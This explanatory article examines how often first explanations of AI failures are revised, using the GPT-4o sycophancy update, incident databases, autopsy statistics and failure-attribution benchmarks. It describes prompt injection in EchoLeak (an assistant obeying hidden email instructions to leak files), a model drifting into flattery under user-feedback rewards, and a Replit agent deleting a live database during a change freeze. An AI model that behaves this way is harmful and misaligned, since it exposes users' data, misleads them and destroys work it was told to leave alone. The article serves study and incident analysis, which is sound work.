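# How often first root-cause analyses of AI system failures turn out wrong

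## What a root-cause analysis of an AI failure is and when it counts as wrong

A root-cause analysis works back from a failure to the conditions that produced it, so that people can change them. The practice comes from engineering and accident investigation. NASA, for example, requires its investigators to identify the direct cause of a mishap, the root causes behind it and any contributing factors, and then to propose corrections. AI companies, and the researchers and journalists who follow them, now publish similar analyses, usually faster and on less evidence. After a chatbot misbehaves or a driverless car hits someone, an explanation typically appears within days. Some of these early explanations hold up, while others name the wrong cause, or a real one that turns out to matter less than another. The share that counts as wrong depends a good deal on how one defines wrong.

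### Causes, triggers and contributing factors

The usual test of a cause is counterfactual, meaning whether the failure would still have happened without that condition if everything else had stayed the same. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has almost the same test in its manual for accident investigators. The manual's definition, repeated in a working paper (ICAO, 2008), is that a cause is something which "if eliminated or avoided would have prevented the occurrence" or would have lessened the damage.

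ICAO's rules also define a weaker category, the contributing factor, whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Here, a contributing factor is something that makes a failure possible or more likely but isn't enough to cause it alone. A trigger is the event that sets the failure off. Suppose an AI office assistant leaks files after reading an email containing hidden malicious instructions. The email is the trigger. The lack of a filter to block it is a contributing factor, and so is the decision to give the assistant access to the files. This leak required all three, so the trigger is no more "the" cause than the other two, even though it is the easiest to see.

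The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues in its position paper *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) that investigators should stop using the word "cause" altogether. It says journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes" and conclude that a few easily avoided errors explain the accident. Investigators in Australia, Brazil and several other countries already avoid the word. The complaint applies even more strongly to AI failures, because the first public explanation often lists causes without a full report to support them.

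The counterfactual test counts too many conditions as causes. Without electricity, for example, there would have been no leak either. A condition is worth naming if somebody could sensibly have changed it, and that depends on who is asking. The test can also miss causes. If two malicious emails arrive and either alone would have caused the failure, removing just one changes nothing, so neither passes. And an investigator can't apply the test until they have said exactly which failure needs explaining. "Why does this chatbot flatter people?" and "Why did it flatter them more after Friday's update?" are different questions and may need different answers.

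### Levels of explanation

AI failures have causes at several levels, from the text the system was reading to the decisions of the company that released it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these causes into system factors (training and design choices that predispose an agent to fail), contextual factors (inputs and conditions that trigger the failure) and cognitive errors (observable mistakes in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does). The paper borrows the idea of a chain of causes from aviation, where a standard classification covers causes from the unsafe act up to the organisation.

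One example from Ezell and colleagues is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. The table shows what Ezell and colleagues could establish about the case from public information, on a slightly finer scale than their own.

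| Level | What an investigator looks for | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The message, file or web page the system was handling | An email with hidden instructions |
| System prompt and harness | The developer's standing instructions, and the software that supplies the model's context, tools and permissions | Software that neither filtered out the email nor stopped the data from leaving |
| Learned tendencies | How the model habitually responds to such input | The model complied, either mistaking the commands for the user's or recognising them and obeying anyway |
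| Training | The data and rewards that produced the tendency | No public finding |
| Organisation | Decisions about testing, access and release | No public finding |

A security engineer who blames the email and a critic who blames the missing filter can both be right, and their explanations point to different repairs. Ezell and colleagues make the same point about prompt injections in general, and add that the boundaries between types of cause blur. For example, a reward function is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. Two accounts conflict only when they give incompatible answers about the same failure at the same level, or when one is presented as the complete explanation.

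The empty cells are typical. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, observe that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents. They can nearly always tell what a system was for, and often what technology it used, but experts have to infer the technical cause. Little about training or company decisions is public, so outside accounts tend to trace a failure no further back than the prompt.

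### Four grades in place of "wrong"

A first account is the earliest public explanation of a failure by someone in a position to investigate it or speak for it. For example, a company might blame a data leak on a malicious email. A later account comes from the same party or another and rests on more evidence. Comparing the two gives the first account one of four grades.

- **Reversed:** later evidence contradicts the named cause. The email arrived after the leak had begun.
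- **Displaced:** the named cause was real but mattered less than another. The email did extract some files, but a faulty permission setting had already exposed most of them.
- **Deepened:** the account stands, and investigators find further causes behind it. The email did it, and the company had skipped the test that would have caught such emails.
- **Confirmed:** a fuller inquiry leaves the account unchanged.

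Calling the first three grades all "wrong" would hide what most people want to know, which is whether the repair was misdirected, as after a reversed account, or sound but incomplete, as after a deepened one. The definition of "wrong" also largely determines the error rate. Counting deepened accounts would make almost every first account wrong, since one can nearly always ask "and why was that?" once more, while counting only reversals would make early explanations look rather reliable. The grades also separate different faults in an inquiry, such as premature closure (accepting an explanation before testing the alternatives) and a stop rule that ends the search before it reaches deeper causes.

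Grades are provisional because the later account can also be mistaken. An account that nobody has re-examined has no grade, because going unchallenged does not confirm it.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with whatever they said. When one user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More serious examples included praise for people who described paranoid delusions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

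The earliest explanation came from OpenAI staff member Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared leaked copies of the two prompts and identified an instruction to match the user's "vibe" as a plausible cause. He later added a correction: OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. This rules out only that phrase, not the whole system message, but both of OpenAI's formal accounts attribute the failure to training, so McLaughlin's explanation counts as reversed. The new prompt did help, and OpenAI credited it with mitigating much of the harm until the old model was back. But a successful fix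 is only weak evidence that the fault lay in the part that was changed, because an instruction can suppress a tendency that came from somewhere else.

OpenAI published its first formal account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The post explains the cause in only a couple of sentences. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so the model drifted towards supportive but insincere answers. The post lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals OpenAI uses to shape its models. A reader could easily have concluded that the company had merely relied too heavily on an established practice.

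OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, is far more specific. It first explains that in reinforcement learning the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

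OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless alone can together push a model towards flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one. The thumbs signal shifts the difference 1.2 points towards the flattering answer, and some other change shifts it by another 1.2. With only one of these changes, the candid answer still scores 0.8 points higher, so testing each change alone would reveal no problem. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points higher, and training pushes the model towards it. Removing either change would have prevented the flip, so both pass the counterfactual test and there is no single root cause.

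The May 2 post also covers the decision to release. OpenAI's launch checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Results looked good in automated tests and in A/B tests, where a small share of users try the new version. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the trial users liked the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

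The May 2 account deepened the April 29 account. It kept excessive weight on user feedback as a cause at the level of training, but added a more exact mechanism and, at the level of the organisation, a missing test and a judgement that overrode the testers. "Deepened" fits better than "displaced" because feedback is the only ingredient that OpenAI described as likely to have amplified the shift, although one could argue that the real trouble was the combination of changes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, also reports that teams who analysed the update found that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

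The same investigation adds detail about how OpenAI handled the release, some of which is hard to reconcile with the May 2 post. The update, known internally as HH, had won its A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back daily, and the product team had come to treat the rate of return as an important measure. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both statements may be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. If they are not, part of the May 2 account has itself been overturned, though its explanation of the training stands.

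### What remained unexplained

Programmer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's April 29 post "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he welcomed the company's follow-up, which reminded him of a good outage postmortem. He was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way for the first time after collecting it for years, and he suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had contributed to the problem. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research gives Willison's suspicion some support. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. None of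 this shows how much memory contributed in April 2025.

A larger gap is that both of OpenAI's posts explain a single update, though the sycophancy seems to have begun earlier. On April 27 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that Altman had begun to receive strange emails from enraptured users in March, before HH existed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, titled a piece *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* The company's own figures suggest that it was not, or not entirely. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the most recent GPT-4o scores 0.145 on a sycophancy test where lower is better,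 and the main GPT-5 chat model scores 0.052. The posts of April 29 and May 2 therefore explain why sycophancy increased, but largely not why the model was already sycophantic before the update.

Research on the origins of sycophancy has complicated the feedback explanation without refuting it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These models are small, and their developers did not train them on live thumbs ratings from a chatbot's users, so the result is more relevant to the general tendency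 than to the April jump.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied data closer to the kind OpenAI used. Across three sets of human preference judgements, they found only a weak overall preference for agreeable answers. In Chatbot Arena, however, where ordinary users vote on responses, users strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, by a margin of 23 points, when they had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Feedback from a product's own users may therefore be riskier than preference data in general.

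The two findings are more compatible than the title of Yang and colleagues' paper suggests. According to a theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), optimising against a reward increases sycophancy when flattering answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers that the model already produces. So the model learns to flatter in earlier training, and feedback then makes flattering answers more common. Only OpenAI could measure how much each contributed to the April update, by retraining the model without the thumbs signal, then without the memory changes, and comparing the results. On May 2 it called its findings an "early assessment", and its August system card described remedies for sycophancy but added nothing about the cause.

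## How often first explanations are revised, as far as this can be counted

Nobody has published a revision rate for explanations of AI failures. Calculating one would require a list of incidents, the first account of each, a better-informed later account, and a grade for each pair of accounts. Public databases list AI incidents, but few entries give a cause that can be checked, and none systematically pairs early explanations with later ones. A 2026 project came closest to measuring this by comparing incident reports with their most detailed sources. Medicine and cloud computing have better figures because hospitals and software companies routinely check some of their own diagnoses.

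### What the incident databases record about causes

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which collects news articles, court filings and other public documents about harm involving AI. Editors group the documents by incident and write a short description of each one. To decide whether AI was involved, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, but they do not test explanations. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the entries as records of public allegations, which the editors do not independently adjudicate.

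Editors attach later reports on an event to its existing entry. They can add a note about what has changed, but this is optional, and the guide advises them to leave most later developments out of the description. An entry can therefore contain both a mistaken first account and the report that corrected it, with nothing to show that the first account was wrong.

Technical causes have their own optional set of labels, called GMF (for goals, methods and failures). An outside annotator with expertise in AI reads the public reports, looks at similar incidents and marks each suspected cause as "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known cause "almost certainly contributes" to the failure, and a potential cause "probably contributes". Annotators have listed "generalization failure", in which a system performs badly in situations unlike its training data,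 as known in 68 incidents and as potential in 24. Pittaras and McGregor, who designed the labels, assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each of the first 41 incidents, so a later investigation could easily confirm some of an incident's labels and overturn others.

Reviewers can upgrade or downgrade these labels (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). A researcher could approximate a revision rate by comparing the database's downloadable snapshots and counting these changes, although some would reflect second thoughts rather than new evidence. Incomplete coverage is a bigger obstacle. In 2024 only 188 of more than 750 incidents had GMF labels, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that no set of labels on the site covered the whole database.

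The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an almost entirely automatic monitor of AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model writes the summary and other details of each incident from three news articles when the incident enters the monitor. The details that the OECD lists include the type of harm, its severity and the country, but not the cause. The monitor takes in articles for four days after an event, and later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. An investigation published long after the event, such as the one by The New York Times into the flattering GPT-4o update, would therefore not change the original entry.

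A third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us* puts the number classified at 1,600. The causal labels cover who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and at what stage of the system's life it arose. The Initiative's *incident overview* lists about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as arising before deployment. These categories are so broad that an incident's labels would often stay the same even if its explanation changed. For example, the GPT-4o update would probably get the same labels whether the fault lay in the system prompt or in the training.

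The tracker's developers have so far checked it on only 10 incidents. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers classified these incidents so the team could compare their answers with those of eight language models. The reviewers were told to use only the reports in the database. This tests whether different readers draw the same conclusion from the same articles, but if the articles blamed the wrong thing, all the readers could agree and be wrong. The team also plans to reclassify the full set with a newer model and revised instructions, which will change some labels without any new evidence.

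Studies that tally the causes of AI incidents mostly have the same limits. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and attributed most of them to the way people used the systems. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) examines how often developers caused incidents at work, and also starts from the AI Incident Database. Such tallies count the causes given in public reports. Journalists can usually see what a user typed but seldom how a company trained its model, so the tallies may overstate the role of use. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) attributes the problem to the databases' reliance mainly on the press and their lack of investigators like those in aviation.

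### A project that checked the reports

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 incidents involving AI agents that first came to light between January 2025 and October 2026. They used AI agents to compare each record with the most detailed source available, such as a company's postmortem or a security advisory. The check confirmed 168 records as they stood and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Two records conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. In one of the conflicts, a headline had reported that an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

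Of the records, 31% needed some change, but fewer than 1% were contradicted outright. Neither figure measures how often first accounts are revised, because the check compares a record with the best source that exists at the time, and that source may itself be a mistaken first account. For example, on the day OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin blamed the system message for ChatGPT's flattery, a record that repeated his explanation accurately would have passed.

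Wang and colleagues also tested some of the blamed causes by experiment. In one case, from July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The report blamed the agent's development work for sharing a database with the live site. The researchers rebuilt the situation offline in two versions, one where running the software's tests would wipe the live data and another that was identical except that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. Removing a suspected cause in this way, called an ablation, is an experimental form of the counterfactual test from the previous section.

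The team built 108 such reconstructions, covering 96 incidents, and ran five current models on them. In 32 reconstructions, the blamed cause raised the rate of harm by a statistically clear margin. In 23, harm occurred, but too rarely to be sure that the blamed cause raised its rate. In 51, harm never occurred. The other 2 had no version without the blamed cause for comparison. Of the 51 without harm, 23 reproduced it with older or weaker models, and 16 more did so after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out. The team could not reproduce the harm in the remaining 12, so the overall success rate was 89%.

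This does not show that 89% of first explanations are right. A successful reconstruction shows that the named cause can produce the harm, but something else may have caused it, or contributed more, in the original incident. An explanation that later evidence displaced would usually still pass, because the cause it named was real. The team also kept adjusting failed reconstructions until they worked or no legitimate change remained, which makes success more likely, and it preferred incidents with the strongest evidence.

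A failed reconstruction also does not refute an account. The reconstruction of EchoLeak, a Copilot weakness that Microsoft had to fix, was one of the 12 that never worked. The model used in it identified the hidden instructions as an attack and did not follow them. Most of the other failed reconstructions were based on reports with little detail about what the agent had seen and done before the harmful step.

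Counting revisions by comparing labels can overstate them, because labelers may disagree about the same evidence. Wang and colleagues had a second model relabel the causes of 72 real-world incidents without seeing the first labels. It chose the same root cause in 55 incidents and a different one in the other 17, nearly a quarter, although the evidence had not changed. When a report named several causes, their rule was to pick the one closest to the agent's decision, and different readers can apply that rule differently. A study of revisions would need to measure this disagreement first and subtract it.

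### Verification bias and the range it leaves

Many incidents never get a stated cause. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the companies involved may lack the technical details, for example if their logs were incomplete or destroyed. Mandatory reporting would therefore not provide a cause for every incident.

Even when a cause has been given, few people go back to check it. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a report documenting 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, so most first explanations would still go unchecked. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

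First accounts that are re-examined are not typical. Implausible-sounding explanations attract critics, so the accounts that investigators re-examine may be wrong more often than average. They could also be wrong less often than average, because incidents with poor records give investigators little to re-examine, and the first accounts of those incidents may be the least reliable.

Verification bias is the error in a measured rate that arises when people check only some of the cases and choose them unevenly. Suppose investigators re-examine 20 of 100 first accounts of AI incidents and find that 12 are wrong. The error rate among the re-examined accounts is 60%, but the rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 12%, if the other 80 are all sound, to 92%, if they are all wrong.

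In general, the overall rate is

*r* = *v* × *p* + (1 − *v*) × *q*

where *v* is the share of accounts that investigators re-examined, *p* is the failure rate among those, and *q* is the failure rate among the rest. Here *v* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.6, while *q* could be anything from 0 to 1. The answer of 60% requires *q* to equal *p*, that is, the unchecked accounts must be exactly as bad as the checked ones. If only one in ten of the unchecked accounts were wrong, the overall rate would be 20%.

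The range is 80 percentage points wide because 80% of the accounts are unchecked. Checking the same 20 more carefully would not narrow it, but choosing the 20 incidents at random would have. The same 12 failures would then support an estimate of 60%, with a conventional margin of error from about 40% to 80%. That is still wide, but it excludes the possibility that first accounts are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. All of these figures depend on the later accounts being correct.

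European rules may eventually produce better data. Sidhu and colleagues report that, under the European Commission's template for serious incidents, companies at first need to give only the likely cause, and give the definitive root causes in a final report. An authority that kept both documents could count how often the explanation changed across all reported incidents, without having to choose which ones to re-examine. However, both accounts would normally come from the same company, so the count would miss any error that the company didn't find or chose not to mention.

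### Diagnoses overturned at autopsy

Doctors have faced the same counting problem for decades. When a patient dies, a pathologist can examine the body and compare the findings with the diagnosis that doctors made during the patient's life. *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine*, a review article, explains the usual way of grading the differences. A class I error is a missed major diagnosis that would have changed treatment and might have affected survival. A class II error is a missed major diagnosis that would not have changed treatment. Classes III and IV cover minor diagnoses.

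The best-known summary is a 2003 meta-analysis by Shojania and colleagues, which pooled 53 autopsy studies published between 1966 and 2002. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies*, a more recent study of 1,800 autopsies in Berlin, reports the meta-analysis's figures. Across the pooled studies, the share of autopsies that revealed a major error ranged from 4.1% to 49.8%, with a median of 23.5%. The share that revealed a class I error ranged from 0 to 20.7%, with a median of 9.0%. The Berlin study found similar rates for 2008, with 27.1% for major errors and 10.7% for class I errors.

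These rates cover only patients who had an autopsy, often a small minority. In *Factors associated with misdiagnosis*, only 289 of 2,076 patients who died over 14 years had one, and 30% of those autopsies revealed major errors. By the same arithmetic as in the AI example, the true rate among all the deaths could be anywhere from 4% to 90%. An intensive-care study, *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings*, is more informative because 53.3% of its patients had an autopsy. The table compares these figures with the invented AI example and the records that Wang and colleagues checked.

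| Cases | Share checked | Errors among those checked | Possible rate among all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented AI example | 20% | 60% | 12% to 92% |
| Deaths over 14 years, major errors | 14% | 30% | 4% to 90% |
| Intensive-care deaths, any discrepancy | 53% | 23% | 12% to 59% |
| AI agent incidents, record contradicted by its source | 97% | under 1% | 1% to 4% |

Medical researchers can usually narrow such wide ranges because they have information about how cases are selected for autopsy. They can compare hospitals that autopsy many of their dead with hospitals that autopsy few, and estimate what the error rate would be if every patient who died had an autopsy. If doctors mainly request autopsies in puzzling cases, the measured error rate should fall as the autopsy rate rises. According to the intensive-care study, Shojania and colleagues concluded that autopsy rates of at least 30%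 to 40% in intensive care probably give a fairly accurate estimate of major misdiagnosis despite the selection. No similar correction is available for AI incidents, because it would require many institutions that each re-examine a known share of their cases.

Researchers also disagree about whether diagnosis has improved. The Berlin study found fewer major errors over time, while the 14-year study found no decrease. A South African study from 2026, *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, reports that class I errors persist and that lung disease is the most frequent source of discrepancies. Misdiagnosis in medicine therefore varies by the kind of illness as well as by hospital and decade. A single rate for AI failures would probably hide similar differences, such as those between a robotaxi crash and a change in a chatbot's tone.

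In these studies, the correct diagnosis would have changed the treatment for under half of the major errors. AI researchers could identify the most important errors in first explanations in a similar way, by asking whether the right explanation would have led to a different repair. The percentages do not transfer to AI failures, because the evidence is different. A doctor has examined the patient, often for days, and the pathologist usually has a body that still shows what went wrong. Many first accounts of AI failures come from people who have never had access to the system, and the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone checks.

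### Misrouted incidents in cloud software, and aviation

Cloud computing is closer to AI in subject matter, and its figures are less exposed to verification bias. When a cloud service fails, a person or an automatic monitor sends the incident to the team whose software seems to be at fault. This assignment is a quick, rough first diagnosis, and a transfer to another team suggests it was wrong or incomplete. Nearly every first assignment is tested, because engineers keep working on an incident until they resolve it.

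*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) measured how often incidents were first assigned to the right team. Of the incidents detected by automatic monitors, 90.7% reached the right team at the first attempt, while 14.3% of those detected by people moved to another team. Sidhu and colleagues, citing the same research, report that people detected 38.3% of the incidents. Together, these figures imply that roughly one in nine first assignments was wrong.

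*DeepTriage* (2020) suggests why this happens. A large provider may have hundreds or thousands of teams, and its services depend on one another in complicated ways, so a fault in one can show up as a failure in another. The monitors in the 2025 study did better partly because their alerts include the name of the service that failed.

The error rate of about 11% does not estimate how often first explanations of AI failures are wrong. Some transfers happen because a repair needs several teams, and these would inflate the figure. A count of transfers also misses cases where the right team settles on the wrong cause. Finding that a problem belongs to the team that trains a model does not explain why the model flatters people. These engineers also have internal logs and monitoring, which most people who explain AI failures in public do not. The difference between the two kinds of detection may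 be more useful than the error rate, because first diagnoses were better when the alert recorded where the fault had appeared.

Aviation has no established rate of revised findings, even though investigators routinely examine serious accidents and publish their conclusions. Some reversals are well known, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board's revised finding on United Airlines Flight 811. A rate is hard to establish partly because early official reports generally set out the facts and leave the cause for the final report. There is often no official first explanation to overturn, only speculation by others, which nobody grades systematically. Even a very low rate of revised final reports would be weak evidence about the reliability of AI companies' first accounts, because a company may publish its first account after a few days of investigation rather than the long inquiry that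 precedes a final report.

A usable rate for AI would have to come from a random sample of incidents. Researchers would draw the incidents from a database, save the first account of each, and ask independent investigators with access to the systems to find the cause without seeing that account. With 100 incidents, the estimated rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Each investigation would take weeks or months, so the study would be expensive, and companies would have to open their records, even on embarrassing incidents. A cheaper approach is to plant a fault in a system and see whether an investigator finds it. The correct diagnosis is then known in advance, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

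## Diagnosis tests in which the true cause is known

When researchers plant a fault in a system, or have experts agree on what went wrong in a recorded failure, they can score every diagnosis, which removes verification bias. Since 2025, researchers have published such tests for AI agents that fail at a task, cloud software that breaks down, and models deliberately trained to have a flaw. In most of these tests an AI model makes the diagnosis, so the scores apply to human investigators only by analogy.

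### Finding the error in an agent's transcript

The best-known test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 transcripts in which a team of AI agents, working in turns, failed to answer a question. The diagnosing model has to name the agent responsible and the step where that agent made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it and continuing properly from there would have led to success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the right answer.

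*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works through one of these transcripts, in which the agents had to count the films that appear in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another overlooked an entry while comparing the rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The decisive error is at step 16, but someone reading only the answer would first see a mistake at step 19.

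In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent that caused a failure was right in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. A different method was best at identifying the step that caused the failure, but it was right in only 14.2% of cases, barely better than the 12% or so expected by chance.

Naming the agent is easier than finding the step, partly because there are fewer candidates. One system in the test has five agents, but its transcripts run to as many as 130 steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a transcript, so a diagnosis can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. To find the step, an investigator has to separate the error from its consequences, which may look just as bad.

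Deng and colleagues raised accuracy on Who&When to 72.3% for identifying the agent at fault and 52.7% for identifying the step. Their method maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follows each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects before choosing one. With the same model, the best of the three 2025 methods found the right step in 31.5% of cases, so newer models and the new method seem to have contributed about equally to the improvement. The new method still identified the right agent but the wrong step in roughly one case in five.

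More complete records also improve diagnosis. Who&When stores what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a transcript in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They built another test, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete records. A model with the full record named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, its scores fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the model rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. Someone who diagnoses a failure from a transcript posted online usually has neither the inputs nor a way to rerun the system.

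A third, broader test is *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), in which a model has to find and classify all 841 errors that annotators marked in 148 transcripts. The best model scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on software repair for getting both the location and the type right, and scores fell as transcripts grew longer. The models date from spring 2025, so these figures are probably out of date. Many of the errors are minor, such as bad formatting, and a model can do well on TRAIL without identifying which error made the task fail.

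Diagnosis methods score highest on planted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro began as successful runs. Who&When Pro's developers inserted one error into each and kept only the runs that then failed. On a sample of these, Deng and colleagues' method named the right agent in 85.4% of cases and the right step in 80.3%, but the right type of error in only 41.0%. An invented fact and a badly filled-in tool request need different repairs, so engineers who are given the right agent and step can still fix the wrong thing.

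| Test and diagnosing method | Source of the true cause | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best 2025 methods (Zhang and colleagues) | Expert labels | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 method (Deng and colleagues) | Expert labels | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, full records (Chen and colleagues) | Expert labels | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When Pro sample, 2026 method (Deng and colleagues) | Planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

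### How firm the "true" causes are

Expert labels are themselves diagnoses. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those cases by discussion. TraceElephant's labellers first worked separately, and their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

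The benchmarks also define the cause of a failure differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the first agent made the decisive error because its error came earliest. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. Both errors pass the counterfactual test, but the same diagnosis would be correct in one benchmark and wrong in the other.

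*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct diagnosis. The researchers asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 transcripts. All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. For example, one expert wanted the agents to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code. The paper concludes that earlier tests made models look bad at diagnosis by accepting only one answer per failure.

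That is probably only partly right. Their experts could mark any number of steps, so some of the disagreement is about which minor mistakes count rather than about the main cause. Deng and colleagues also more than tripled the 2025 step score with the same labels, so the labels can't have been the main reason earlier methods scored low. Still, if experts disagree this much, some diagnoses that score as wrong are defensible. Others would count as displaced rather than reversed, but the benchmarks don't distinguish the two.

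Planting an error removes doubt about the cause, but it can leave traces that give the error away. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a simple program that looks only at the words of one step at a time and can't compare them with the rest of the transcript. It found the planted error in all 311 transcripts from one part of Who&When Pro. On a second benchmark, which mixes planted and natural failures, it found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which read the transcript as it unfolded, found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones.

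Planted errors were therefore much easier for a program that relied on telltale wording, but no easier for a model that read the whole account. The comparison is imperfect because all the coding failures in that benchmark were planted, while most of the natural failures came from other tasks. When Xu and Gao looked only at those other tasks, the program's advantage on planted errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, a difference that could be chance with so few cases. But models they trained on planted errors did learn to depend on the traces left by planting. These models scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

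### Software failures

Engineers have been diagnosing faults in cloud software for longer, using telemetry (logs, performance measurements and records of requests passing between services). OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, contains 335 real failures and 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The diagnosing model is given a half-hour window and must identify which component failed, why, and when the trouble began, to within a minute. Some cases require only part of this, and a case counts as solved only if every required item is right. The best model at launch solved about 11% of cases, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026).

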